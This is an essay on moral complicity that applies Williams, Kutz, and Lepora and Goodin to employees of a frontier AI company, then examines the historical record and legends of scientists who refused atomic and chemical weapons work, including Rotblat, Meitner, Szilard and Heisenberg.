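George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has taken a job to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on regardless. If George refuses, the job will go to a rival who has no scruples and will push the research faster. The older man is making the offer partly because this rival's zeal alarms him.

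The philosopher Bernard Williams invented the case of George for his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George can't justify refusing by its consequences, because refusing makes things worse, but Williams thinks George is still permitted to refuse.

His second example is harder. Jim, on a botanical expedition, wanders into a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as a guest's privilege, the chance to shoot one villager and have the others go free. If Jim declines, a soldier named Pedro will shoot all twenty. The villagers beg Jim to accept, and Williams thinks he probably should.

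### The argument from integrity

Utilitarians, who judge actions only by their effects on everyone's well-being, would tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot. Williams objects to the reasoning behind both answers.

1. Utilitarians hold a person as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does himself.
2. What George ought to do therefore depends on other people's plans. He must take the job because his rival is zealous, and if the rival were lazy the answer might change.
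3. Some commitments are what a person's life is about, and George's opposition to these weapons may be one of them.
4. A theory that tells him to drop such a commitment whenever other people's plans tip the total cuts him off from his own convictions as the source of what he does.
5. So the theory attacks his integrity, in the literal sense of his wholeness as a person.

Glover and 80,000 Hours advised people in George's position to consider the side effects of taking the job. Williams finds this a poor defence, because George is too obscure to set an example and a consistent utilitarian can't give much weight to guilt that is unwarranted by utilitarian standards.

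The obvious objection to Williams is that George protects his own integrity while other people suffer the consequences. His more enthusiastic rival might produce a deadlier weapon. Williams considers a version of this charge against Jim, that refusing would be "self-indulgent squeamishness". He answers that the charge assumes what it is supposed to prove. It treats Jim's revulsion as just an unpleasant feeling, which obviously counts for almost nothing against twenty lives. But Jim feels revulsion because he thinks killing the man would be wrong, and calling him squeamish doesn't show that he is mistaken.

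This answers the accusation of squeamishness, but a critic can still ask, without appealing to feelings, why strangers should suffer for George's commitment. Williams can only reply that the rival's weapon would be mainly the rival's doing. He accepts that the villagers' relatives could truthfully tell Jim "You could have prevented it", but denies that Jim, by refusing, would have made Pedro shoot.

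This argument helps an AI researcher less than it helps George. George is committed to opposing a kind of weapon. A researcher who fears extinction is mostly committed to people's survival, and if her replacement would be more reckless, that commitment may give her a reason to take the job. A colleague who has no such commitment also has no reason of integrity to refuse. If he is wrong to help build a dangerous model, it must be because of what he is helping to do. That would make it a case of complicity, which is responsibility for taking part in or assisting a wrong that others commit or that a group commits together.

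### Kutz: intending to take part

Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), mentions firing squads in which one rifle holds a blank, so that each soldier can hope he fired it. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* gives his figures, in which 1,000 aircraft carrying 8,000 crew started a firestorm that would have killed just as many people if 999 had flown. Every airman could truthfully say that he made no difference and had no control over the outcome. Kutz thinks that neither fact excuses a person who took part in what the group did, though most of us think that either would.

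Under his Complicity Principle, which Pauer-Studer quotes in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018), a person is accountable for what others do if she intentionally participates in their wrong or in the harm they cause. She is accountable for everything they do together, "independently of the actual difference I make".

A person participates intentionally if she means to do her part towards a goal the group shares. When one friend brings the wine and another brings the cheese, each can say "we had a picnic". Kutz calls this inclusive authorship, in contrast to the exclusive authorship each friend has of buying the wine or the cheese.

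Employees of large organisations tend to describe their own part narrowly. In one of Kutz's examples, an engineer designs control modules for a company that he has reason to believe puts some of them into land mines. He may have doubts about the company's aims, but he is complicit because he keeps working with it. In another example, Miriam, a pacifist, works in a university laboratory on technology that the US Defense Department pays for and will probably use in weapons. She says that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project.

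Pauer-Studer doubts that this reply works, because some people deceive themselves so well that they feel no tension between what they do and how they describe it. *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* (Lawson 2013) would widen the principle to cover anyone who knowingly participates, so Miriam's exact intention would matter less.

### Lepora and Goodin: grading the contribution

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, who has worked for the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. They begin with three minimum conditions. A person must voluntarily do something that contributes to someone else's wrong. She must know that it contributes, or be at fault for not knowing. And she must know that the other person's act is wrong, or be at fault for not knowing that.

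A person can be complicit in a wrong without joining in or wanting it to happen. Someone who gives money to a Scout troop contributes to its project without becoming a Scout, and Lepora and Goodin criticise Kutz for conflating contribution with participation.

A person whose own act forms part of the wrong is a co-principal, which is worse than being complicit. According to Lepora and Goodin's précis *On complicity and compromise* (2017), she bears full responsibility along with the other co-principals. Someone who only keeps company with wrongdoers, or forgives them afterwards, is not complicit unless this affects what the wrongdoers do.

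Between these extremes, Lepora and Goodin make blame depend on four factors.

- **Badness** is how bad the wrong itself is, regardless of how much the wrongdoer is to blame for it. If Sam forces Jim to kill a woman by threatening Jim's wife, the killing is still very bad even though Jim has an excuse.
- **Responsibility** depends on whether the contributor acted voluntarily, and on whether she knew or should have known that she was contributing and that the act was wrong.
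- **Contribution** is how much she added to the wrong, or could have been expected to add.
- **Shared purpose** is how far her aims overlap with the wrongdoer's, how strongly she holds them and how far they guide what she does.

Lawford-Smith's *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?* sets out six components of contribution. Centrality combines the size of the contribution with the probability that the wrong depends on it. Proximity is greater when fewer chances and choices remain between the act and the wrong. The other four are whether anyone can reverse the act, whether it is part of a repeated pattern, whether the contributor helped make the plan or only follows it, and whether she and the wrongdoer each adjust to what the other does.

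Reagle's *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* (2018) gives the formula as

blame = (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*)

where the letters stand for responsibility, badness, contribution and shared purpose. A bank clerk who opens the vault at gunpoint has an *R* of zero and so bears no blame. Someone with an *S* of zero can still bear a lot. The second term is odd, because it leaves out badness: sharing a shoplifter's purposes would add as much blame as sharing a murderer's. Nobody has a scale for these quantities anyway, so the formula is more useful as a list of what to consider than as a calculation.

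### Four people at a frontier AI company

Suppose a frontier AI company is about to train a model that its executives think has a 1 in 100 chance of causing human extinction, and that training it would be wrong. Both theories need the second assumption, since nobody can be complicit in something that isn't wrong. Whether the company itself can be responsible, as well as its executives, is a separate question.

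A researcher who designs the training run bears responsibility under either theory. Kutz requires only that she intend to do her part in building the model, and she plainly does. For Lepora and Goodin, if the wrong is training the model, her work is part of it and she may be a co-principal. If the wrong is releasing the model, and others decide to release it, she is complicit and her contribution is large. Having no say in the plan would not clear her. Lepora and Goodin imagine two scientists working on a nuclear bomb, one who helps form the plan and one who does a technical job to order, purely for pay, and they regard both as complicit.

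Kutz thinks it doesn't matter how easily the company could replace an engineer who keeps its data centre powered and cooled, but Lepora and Goodin think it does. They define the centrality of his act as the share of the ways the wrong might come about, weighted by probability, in which his act is necessary. If there are three ways to get the data centre running on time, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and only the first needs him, its centrality is a half. If a dozen contractors could do his job, it is close to zero.

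On Lepora and Goodin's theory, being replaceable reduces a contributor's blame but rarely removes it. When four marksmen hit a prisoner at the same moment, Lepora and Goodin still call each shot potentially essential, because the other guns might have jammed.

The company's accountant pays the electricity bill and files the accounts. She follows other people's plans, and many decisions stand between her work and a catastrophe, so Lepora and Goodin would blame her very little. Kutz's theory gives no clear answer. If she is like Miriam, she is accountable for the same wrong as the training researcher, although Levine points out that Kutz thinks people who directly cause a harm have more to answer for. But she could do identical work for a bakery, so it is hard to see why her work should involve any intention about AI models. If she did the same accounts for an outside firm, she would probably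 stop being a participant in Kutz's sense, which seems too large a change when her contribution is the same and only her employer differs.

Lawford-Smith also objects that, on Kutz's theory, accountability seems to run in both directions. In her example, Manu wants to clear a park so that his workmates can play rugby, so he shouts at some picnickers, kicks their plates and spits in their salad. Because he did this for the sake of the game, the players appear to be accountable for it. By the same reasoning, the accountant would have to answer for a researcher who stole data to speed up the project.

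The safety researcher is the hardest of the four to judge. If her tests only make a disaster less likely, she contributes nothing to the wrong. But good test results may give the executives the confidence to go ahead, and safety methods can make a model easier to sell, as Remmelt Ellen argued. In that case Lepora and Goodin would call her complicit even though she shares none of the executives' recklessness. On Kutz's theory, her complicity depends on whether she intends to help the company build its model or to stop it from building an unsafe one. Comparing her with Miriam doesn't settle this, because the Defense Department wants Miriam's results for weapons, whereas the safety researcher's results might prevent a release.

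### Complicity in a risk

No AI model has caused a catastrophe on this scale, and perhaps none will. The four employees can be complicit now only if imposing the risk is itself a wrong. That is plausible, since a drunk driver who gets home safely has still acted wrongly. Lepora and Goodin's theory applies well to such cases because they judge a contribution by what the person could have expected when she made it, whether or not the wrong ever happens. People can therefore hold each other accountable for the risk before any catastrophe.

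In *Complicity*, Bazargan-Forward (2017) compares two murders. In one, a man asks a friend to kill his enemy and thinks there is a 60 percent chance the friend will do it. In the other, he builds a killing machine that works 60 percent of the time. If the enemy dies, the man is liable on the same basis in both cases, even though the friend chose freely to kill in the first. So a researcher can't excuse herself by saying that the executives will make the final decision. Their decision reduces her responsibility only to the extent that it makes a disaster less likely.

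Not every risk is a wrong. Airlines endanger the people beneath their flight paths, but only slightly and under public rules. The risk considered here is far larger, since a 1 in 100 chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and nobody asked the 8 billion whether they accept it.

The executives may reply that a rival would impose the same risk a month later, so they add little to the total. In a similar example from Bazargan-Forward, a villain raises money from hundreds of criminals to hire an assassin and receives far more than he needs, so no single donation makes a difference. Bazargan-Forward argues that donors can still be liable, because a person can be liable for what someone else does at her behest. This fits a frontier AI company's investors better than its accountant, because the executives don't act on the accountant's instructions.

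### Employees who think they are reducing the danger

Many employees would deny that their company is doing anything wrong, because they think it lowers the overall risk, much as Carlsmith thinks that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. If they are right, there is no wrong for them to share in. If they are mistaken, Lepora and Goodin would ask whether they should have taken the time and effort to find out. People whose work might kill everyone, and whose salaries give them a motive to believe it won't, should have put a good deal of time and effort into finding out.

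Suppose two engineers do the same job. One believes that the work is dangerous and wrong, and the other has never given it much thought. The first clearly meets Lepora and Goodin's knowledge conditions, while the second meets them only if his ignorance is his own fault. The first may therefore be more to blame, although the selection argument implies that she is the one who should stay. This result is awkward, but we usually do blame people more for doing what they believe to be wrong, and ignorance is a weak excuse at a frontier AI company.

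Some employees stay to hold the project back, which is roughly what the older chemist wanted George to do. An engineer who only pretends to do her part may lack the intention that Kutz requires for complicity. Lepora and Goodin hold that her opposition lowers her blame but doesn't cancel her contribution. If she does nine tenths of a normal engineer's work and quietly delays the rest, the work she completes still contributes to the project.

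Pauer-Studer's main example shows how working from inside can go wrong. Konrad Morgen was a judge in the SS courts who investigated unauthorised killings in the concentration camps. He arrested the Gestapo chief at Auschwitz for 2,000 murders and obtained a warrant against Adolf Eichmann, though only for misappropriating diamonds. He could do nothing about the extermination programme, because Hitler and Himmler were behind it. Himmler allowed Morgen's most important trial to go ahead because it would deter camp commandants from corruption.

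In Pauer-Studer's view, Morgen was complicit because he saw himself as a judge serving justice while working in an institution that made justice impossible. She doesn't think belonging to a harmful organisation is enough for complicity, since some members try to subvert it. Her test is whether a person's account of their job is coherent, given what the organisation does.

The test also applies to safety staff at an AI company, though such a company is nothing like the SS. A researcher who says her job is to keep models safe should ask whether anyone at the company can stop a release on safety grounds, and whether anyone ever has. If the executives override every warning, her account of her job is incoherent, even if her objections are sincere.

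### Leaving, staying and making amends

Lepora and Goodin think that complicity can sometimes be the right choice on balance. One of their main cases is the camps for Rwandan refugees after the 1994 genocide. The organisers of the killing controlled much of the food there, so agencies that fed the refugees also sustained the killers. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew, while other agencies stayed. Lepora and Goodin hold that someone who contributes to a wrong for the sake of a greater good should admit the wrong and not claim that her good intentions removed it.

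The clean-hands objection is strongest here. If a researcher's presence lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation, and leaving just to avoid complicity would be very hard to defend. Williams's verdict on Jim also supports staying. But Jim knows what will happen if he refuses, while the researcher has only her own estimate of the good she does, which she has a strong incentive to exaggerate. The villagers also beg Jim to accept, whereas nobody has asked the people the company endangers whether they want her to stay.

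Lawford-Smith points out that Lepora and Goodin don't explain what a complicit person owes. She suggests that stopping is normally better than continuing and making amends, unless stopping is impossible or asks too much. Shoppers can hardly avoid every sweatshop product, so they may owe only amends. Most AI researchers can find other work, so for them complicity is first of all a reason to leave. Giving away part of their salary is no substitute, because they would still be contributing. How strong the reason to leave is depends on the four factors. It is strong for the training researcher, but so weak for the accountant that ordinary needs like those of George's family could outweigh it.

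A researcher who leaves still has duties arising from the work she has already done. Levine thinks that the Dresden airmen owed regret, remembrance and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with Germany after the war. They could not undo the firestorm, but a researcher who has helped to create a risk can still help to reduce it, for example by explaining a model's weaknesses to regulators or by working on safeguards. Occasionally she can do this only inside the company. The duty to make amends is then a reason to stay, provided she gives up the work that made her complicit.

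## Scientists who refused weapons work: the record and the legends

Real scientists have faced George's choice, and campaigners often hold up those who refused as examples. The best known is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who left Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, in December 1944. Scientific American's *The Manhattan Project Shows Scientists’ Moral and Ethical Responsibilities* urges today's researchers to learn from him. His story is mostly true, though less simple than he made it sound, but another such story, that German physicists kept an atomic bomb from Hitler, is mostly false.

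### Rotblat's account of why he left

Rotblat had helped start the work he later abandoned. Early in 1939 he found that uranium atoms release neutrons when they split. He saw that these neutrons might split other atoms, and that this could make a bomb possible. That April he moved to Liverpool to work under James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. In November, after Germany had overrun Poland, he proposed research on a bomb to Chadwick, according to the Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat*. He reasoned that if Hitler might get a bomb, Britain needed one to deter him from using it.

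*Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay Rotblat published in 1985, describes how this justification failed. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked over dinner at the Chadwicks' house in Los Alamos that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing most of the fighting against Germany. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Rotblat about a nuclear arms race after the war. Rotblat also saw that the work was taking the Americans so long that a German bomb seemed unlikely. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up their bomb project, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to ...", and he asked to leave.

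Security officers then showed Chadwick a dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had been meeting a friend in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against the rules. He showed that agents had invented conversations on particular dates, and the intelligence chief admitted that the dossier was worthless. But the chief insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, Tola, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve. On the way, a box of his research notes and letters vanished from a train, and he never got it back.

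### What later research adds

Rotblat published this account forty years after the events, and his tellings differ in some details. In the 1985 essay, Groves called subduing the Soviets the real purpose of the project. In one interview, quoted by the Department of Energy, he called it the whole purpose, and in another, the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, only one of the purposes. The gist is believable, because Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the day he took charge.

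But the remark can't have made Rotblat leave, since he stayed for about eight months after hearing it. He told the physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who wrote about their correspondence in The New York Review of Books in 2005, that he left because of the news about Germany. The date of that news is uncertain. The Department of Energy puts it in November 1944, but Rotblat insisted in 1989 that Chadwick had told him in October. That would be before Alsos, the Allied mission investigating German nuclear research, found its main evidence in Strasbourg. Rotblat explained this by saying that Chadwick had seen earlier intelligence, which is quite possible.

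Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports a more serious doubt from Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown, who argues that Rotblat was pushed out. Rotblat had turned down British citizenship because he meant to go home to Poland, and Groves had made an exception to let him in. In late 1944, French scientists working for the British wanted to visit Paris and see their old boss, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who was a Communist. Groves was alarmed, and the dispute gave Chadwick a reason to remove everyone who wasn't British from the British team. Chadwick also had work for Rotblat in Liverpool. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, quotes Chadwick on the "very obvious advantages" of having Rotblat back there, where he would know more about cyclotrons (a type of particle accelerator) than anyone else in England.

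*Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) finds Rotblat's archived papers inconsistent with parts of his story. Rotblat had warned that he was leaving out personal matters that might be important.

None of this shows that Rotblat invented his objection. He could have wanted to leave a project whose managers also wanted him gone, and Brown calls the true story "no less noble" than the one Rotblat told. But these facts make his case weaker evidence about the power of conscience. If his departure solved a diplomatic problem for Chadwick, it did little harm to the people running the project.

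Rotblat didn't leave nuclear work at once, either. According to Wellerstein, Brown pointed out that Rotblat spent several years after the war teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would join the British atomic programme. By the time Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, he had moved to a London medical college to work on radiation and cancer.

Rotblat suffered for some of his choices. The United States barred him from returning until 1964 because of the spying accusation, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. He also told Brown that Chadwick had warned him he would never become a fellow of the Royal Society if he took the medical job. The society did elect him, but not until he was 86. If the delay was a penalty, it was for leaving nuclear physics rather than for leaving Los Alamos.

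### Whether he was the only one

The Department of Energy calls Rotblat the only wartime scientist to leave Los Alamos for moral reasons. No historian has identified another, but the claim is almost impossible to prove. Rotblat's official reason for leaving was his wife, and if he had never written his essay, historians would probably count him among the people who went home for family reasons. They would have the same trouble recognizing anyone else who left for moral reasons, agreed to keep them private, and never spoke about them.

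The claim also covers only people who joined and then left. *In Praise of Those Who Would Not Build the Bomb* (Watkins, 2011) lists several others who never joined.

- Max Born, a German Jewish physicist in Edinburgh, refused to work on the British bomb project because he thought it detestable to fight Hitler by killing civilians.
- Franco Rasetti had worked with Enrico Fermi in Rome on research that led to the first reactors. He took a post at a university in Quebec that had no physics department, and told his former colleagues that he objected to using nuclear research for war.
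- Leon Katz, a Canadian physicist, improved the accuracy of the US Navy's guns but declined to work on the bomb.

The American physicist Isidor Rabi fits neither group. He turned down a senior post at Los Alamos, partly because he didn't want three centuries of physics to culminate in the atomic bomb and partly because he thought radar would do more to win the war. But he advised the laboratory throughout and watched the first test.

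Watkins argues that the refusers were right because Germany never built a bomb, but nobody could have known that in 1942. Born has a better defence, since his objection to killing civilians would have held even if Germany had been close to building one. Watkins also observes that nobody could have built the bomb if every scientist had refused. This is true, but each scientist had to decide without knowing whether the others would refuse, and nearly all of them agreed to help.

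Born advised his colleague Klaus Fuchs to stay out of the British project, but Fuchs joined, went on to Los Alamos and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. His refusal might have mattered a good deal, because his importance came from what he knew and whom he told, not from the labour he contributed.

### What Rotblat's departure and his later work changed

There is no sign that Rotblat's departure slowed the bomb. His measurements of the gamma rays that uranium gives off when it splits were useful, but the hardest problem at Los Alamos was implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. Other people were solving that problem, and the laboratory tested a plutonium bomb less than seven months after he sailed.

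His colleagues gave him a farewell party without knowing why he was leaving, so his example had no chance to spread. The security officers let him leave but would not let him explain why, which suggests they worried more about what he might say than about losing a physicist.

It is hard to know how many colleagues would have followed Rotblat. He concluded from conversations before he left and long afterwards that most scientists on the project had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work. Among those who did have qualms, the most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some expected it to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to oppose its use after that. Others agreed that the work should have stopped once Germany was out of the race, but feared for their careers. An explanation from Rotblat might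 have persuaded this last group, but it would probably have done little to sway the rest.

Rotblat had far more influence after the war, though not immediately. He proposed a moratorium on research related to nuclear weapons (Underwood, 2009, *Joseph Rotblat*). His colleagues in Liverpool liked the idea, but left-wing physicists attacked it because a halt would have left the United States with a monopoly until the Soviet Union caught up. Companies that refuse to pause AI development on their own make a similar argument about their rivals.

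In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test covered a Japanese fishing boat in radioactive dust. A scientist who had analysed the dust told Rotblat the results, and Rotblat worked out from them that most of the bomb's energy came from splitting uranium, so it produced much more radioactive fallout than the public had been told. He published this despite official opposition. The next year he signed a manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein against nuclear weapons, and in 1957 he helped to organise the first Pugwash Conference, named after the Canadian village where it was held. Throughout the Cold War, Soviet and Western scientists could talk privately about arms control at the Pugwash meetings. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

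The best case for Pugwash's influence is the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. At a Pugwash meeting in 1964, American scientists argued that such defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through. Soviet leaders rejected this at first, and as late as 1967 the premier, Alexei Kosygin, told the Americans that defensive weapons were harmless. The Soviet Union signed the treaty five years later. According to Spencer's *The impact of Pugwash*, Rotblat gave much of the credit to two Soviet physicists who attended the conferences, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov.

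Rotblat was not a neutral judge of Pugwash. The Soviet government had other reasons to sign, since missile defences were expensive and didn't work well. Still, the scientists had the right contacts and were making the argument years before their government accepted it, so it is reasonable to think they helped.

This would have been possible without Rotblat's resignation from Los Alamos, since many other Pugwash members had stayed on the Manhattan Project to the end. His expertise mattered more, and part of it came from the project, where he had learned about the possibility of a hydrogen bomb.

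### Lise Meitner's refusal

Lise Meitner had a stronger connection to the bomb than almost any other scientist who refused to work on it. In the last days of 1938 she and her nephew, Otto Frisch, worked out that the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had split the uranium nucleus in Berlin. Meitner was born Jewish and had fled Germany that summer. In 1943 the British invited her to join the scientists, Frisch among them, going to America to work on the bomb. She answered, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" Today in Science History's *Lise Meitner Quotes* traces the words to Ruth Lewin Sime's 1996 biography, and historians accept that she refused.

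By refusing, Meitner gave up a chance to escape an unhappy position. Frisch (1970), in *Lise Meitner. 1878-1968*, recalls that she felt isolated at her institute in Stockholm, with few students and little help. At Los Alamos she would have worked among old friends. Her refusal had no visible effect on the bomb. The project had plenty of physicists by then and no longer needed her to explain fission.

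After Hiroshima, newspapers made up stories about Lise Meitner. Scientific American's programme *How Antisemitism and Professional Betrayal Marred Lise Meitner’s Scientific Legacy* describes reports that she had escaped from Germany with the secret of the bomb in her handbag, and that she had refused to build one for Hitler. Neither can be true, because she left months before anyone knew that uranium could split. The programme itself repeats a smaller error by naming Einstein as the other great physicist who stayed out of the bomb project. He had no chance to refuse, because the US Army had judged him a security risk in 1940.

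### Clara Immerwahr's death

The evidence of a protest is much weaker for Clara Immerwahr, a chemist married to Fritz Haber, who directed Germany's first large chlorine gas attack at Ypres in April 1915. She shot herself about ten days later. *The weaponization of artificial intelligence*, a paper warning the public about AI weapons, repeats the common belief that her husband's work on gas drove her to suicide.

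Clara Immerwahr may well have hated her husband Fritz Haber's work on poison gas, and acquaintances said decades later that she did. But no suicide note survives, and she had been unhappy for years in a marriage that had ended her scientific career. The historians Bretislav Friedrich and Dieter Hoffmann reviewed the sources in 2016 and found little to support the claim that she was an outspoken pacifist who died in protest. That image dates mostly from the 1990s. Haber left for the eastern front within a day or so of her death to prepare another gas attack.

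### Keeping fission secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, tried to keep research secret rather than refuse to do it. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group was racing to find out whether splitting uranium released neutrons. Szilard warned that if it did, someone might build extremely dangerous bombs, and he hoped physicists would agree not to publish.

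Joliot's group published anyway, in March. Szilard and Fermi had reached similar results in New York and had asked an American journal to hold back their papers. In early April Joliot turned down another appeal because he believed in open science, wanted credit for the discovery, and knew other groups were close behind. An American team had already reported some neutrons from uranium. The New York physicists then released their papers too.

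On 22 April Joliot's group published an estimate that each splitting nucleus released about 3.5 neutrons. The true figure is nearer 2.5, but either is enough for a chain reaction. Within days, two groups of German physicists alerted their government. One group, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth in Hamburg, told the army that the first country to use the new explosive would have an unsurpassable advantage. So publication probably brought forward the start of the German project, though perhaps only by weeks or months. On the other side, Rotblat recalled in 1989 that a German article mentioning military uses had added to his fear of a Nazi bomb.

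Secrecy worked better in 1940, when Britain was at war and American physicists were more willing to cooperate. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them. Fermi's group at Columbia University had measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs and found that very pure graphite would work. Fermi disliked secrecy, but Szilard persuaded the university not to publish the measurements.

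In January 1941 Walther Bothe, a leading German physicist, measured graphite in Heidelberg and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. His sample was most likely impure. One atom of boron absorbs as many slow neutrons as roughly 200,000 atoms of carbon, so five boron atoms per million carbon atoms double the absorption. The Germans chose heavy water instead. They got nearly all of it from one plant in Norway, which Norwegian commandos sabotaged in 1943 and American aircraft then bombed.

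Some writers conclude that Szilard's silence kept the bomb from Hitler. For that to be true, four things had to hold.

1. German physicists would have read the Columbia results if a journal had printed them.
2. The results would have persuaded them that graphite could work.
3. Germany would then have made enough pure graphite for a reactor.
4. A graphite reactor would have led to a bomb before the war ended.

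The first is very likely, since American journals still reached Germany in 1940. The second is more doubtful, because the German army already had reason to question Bothe's result. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out in 1941 that impurities could explain it and told the army. According to the historian Mark Walker, army officials understood that purer graphite might do but judged it too expensive, given that heavy water was available from Norway. Published results from Columbia would have strengthened Hanle's case and might have changed the decision.

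The fourth is the weakest. Fermi started the first reactor, built with graphite, in December 1942. The United States then needed two and a half years, about 130,000 workers at the peak and huge factories out of reach of enemy bombers to build weapons. Germany lacked the spare labour and the safety from bombing. A working reactor might have persuaded its leaders to try, but they would probably have failed. The secrecy over graphite may have delayed the German reactor project considerably, but it is much less likely to have prevented a bomb.

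Szilard was not refusing weapons work, either. He wanted to keep the results from Germany while his own side used them, and in August 1939 he had drafted the letter in which Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. Another drawback of such secrecy is that outsiders may notice it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet bomb project.

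### Heisenberg and the bomb that Germany did not build

After the war a story spread that Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German uranium project, had withheld a bomb from Hitler. Its main source was *Brighter Than a Thousand Suns*, a bestseller by the journalist Robert Jungk, published in German in 1956. Klaus Gottstein, a physicist who worked at Heisenberg's institute after the war, writes in *New Insights?* that Heisenberg was relieved that a bomb was technically difficult and felt no enthusiasm for overcoming the difficulties. According to Gottstein, Jungk turned this into a secret plan to deny Hitler a weapon that Heisenberg could have built.

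Heisenberg wrote to Jungk to correct some of this. In one letter he said he did not want anyone to think he had resisted Hitler, and he felt ashamed when he thought of the men who had tried to kill Hitler in July 1944. Jungk printed part of the letter in the Danish edition of his book but left that passage out, so readers took the letter as confirmation of the story.

Wartime documents contradict the legend that Heisenberg and his colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker hid the idea of a bomb from their government. In 1940 Weizsäcker told the army that a reactor could produce a new element usable as an explosive. In February 1942 Heisenberg told senior officials that pure uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily, would be an explosive of unimaginable power.

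The army had by then decided that a bomb would come too late for the war. In June 1942 the scientists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that they would need at least three to five years to build one with the resources they had, according to German History in Documents and Images. Speer dropped the idea of a bomb, and the scientists continued small-scale research on a reactor but never got one to work.

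German physicists' advice that an atomic bomb would take too long did more to prevent a German bomb than any known refusal did to prevent an American one. But the advice was apparently sincere, and a sincere estimate is not an act of conscience, even if the person giving it is glad of the answer. Heisenberg wrote in 1947 that circumstances had spared German physicists the decision whether to make atomic bombs, and most historians now think something close to this.

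### What the Farm Hall recordings and Bohr's letters show

From July 1945 to January 1946, Britain held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016), also by Gottstein, notes that the transcripts stayed secret for more than forty years. The transcripts cover the evening of 6 August 1945, when the prisoners heard about Hiroshima.

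At first Heisenberg didn't believe the news. When Hahn asked how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, Heisenberg estimated about a tonne. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. A week later he gave the others a lecture with a far better answer. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* reports that the physicist Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, thought this proved Heisenberg had never worked on a bomb, since he could have derived the right figure whenever he tried. Bethe is probably right, but it doesn't follow that Heisenberg had moral reasons for not trying. He may have thought a bomb was out of reach. Someone in Germany had already made a better estimate than his first one, since an army report of early 1942 said a bomb would need between 10 and 100 kilograms.

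That same evening, Weizsäcker suggested that the physicists had failed because they had not really wanted to succeed. Hahn replied that he didn't believe it but was thankful they had failed. Heisenberg said they would not have had the moral courage in 1942 to ask the government for 120,000 workers. Max von Laue, a prisoner who had openly opposed the Nazis and had taken no part in the uranium project, later described how the others developed their version of events over meals, with Weizsäcker in the lead. He wrote in 1959 that he had not heard anyone mention an ethical point of view.

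Heisenberg visited Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941, and later suggested that he had been looking for a way for physicists on both sides to avoid making bombs. After reading the Danish edition of Jungk's book, Bohr drafted several letters to Heisenberg but never sent them. The Niels Bohr Archive released them with related papers in 2002. In the drafts, Bohr recalled Heisenberg saying that Germany would win, and that atomic weapons would decide the war if it went on long enough. Bohr had the impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop them under Heisenberg's leadership, and he remembered no hint that Heisenberg was trying to prevent it.

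Bohr wrote the drafts about sixteen years after the meeting, and Heisenberg may have spoken vaguely because he feared the secret police. So the drafts can't settle what Heisenberg intended, but they do show that Bohr heard nothing he could recognise as an offer to cooperate.

Jungk withdrew his version in 1990, in a foreword to the German edition of a book by Walker. He regretted having spread the myth of passive resistance by German physicists, and blamed his excessive respect for the men he had interviewed. Writers still disagree about Heisenberg's motives. Kant's *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* places Thomas Powers and Paul Lawrence Rose at opposite extremes. Powers presents Heisenberg as a resistance fighter, while Rose thinks he would have built a bomb if he had understood how. Most historians are somewhere in between, and think he worked loyally enough on a project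 that never came near a weapon.

### What the legends excuse

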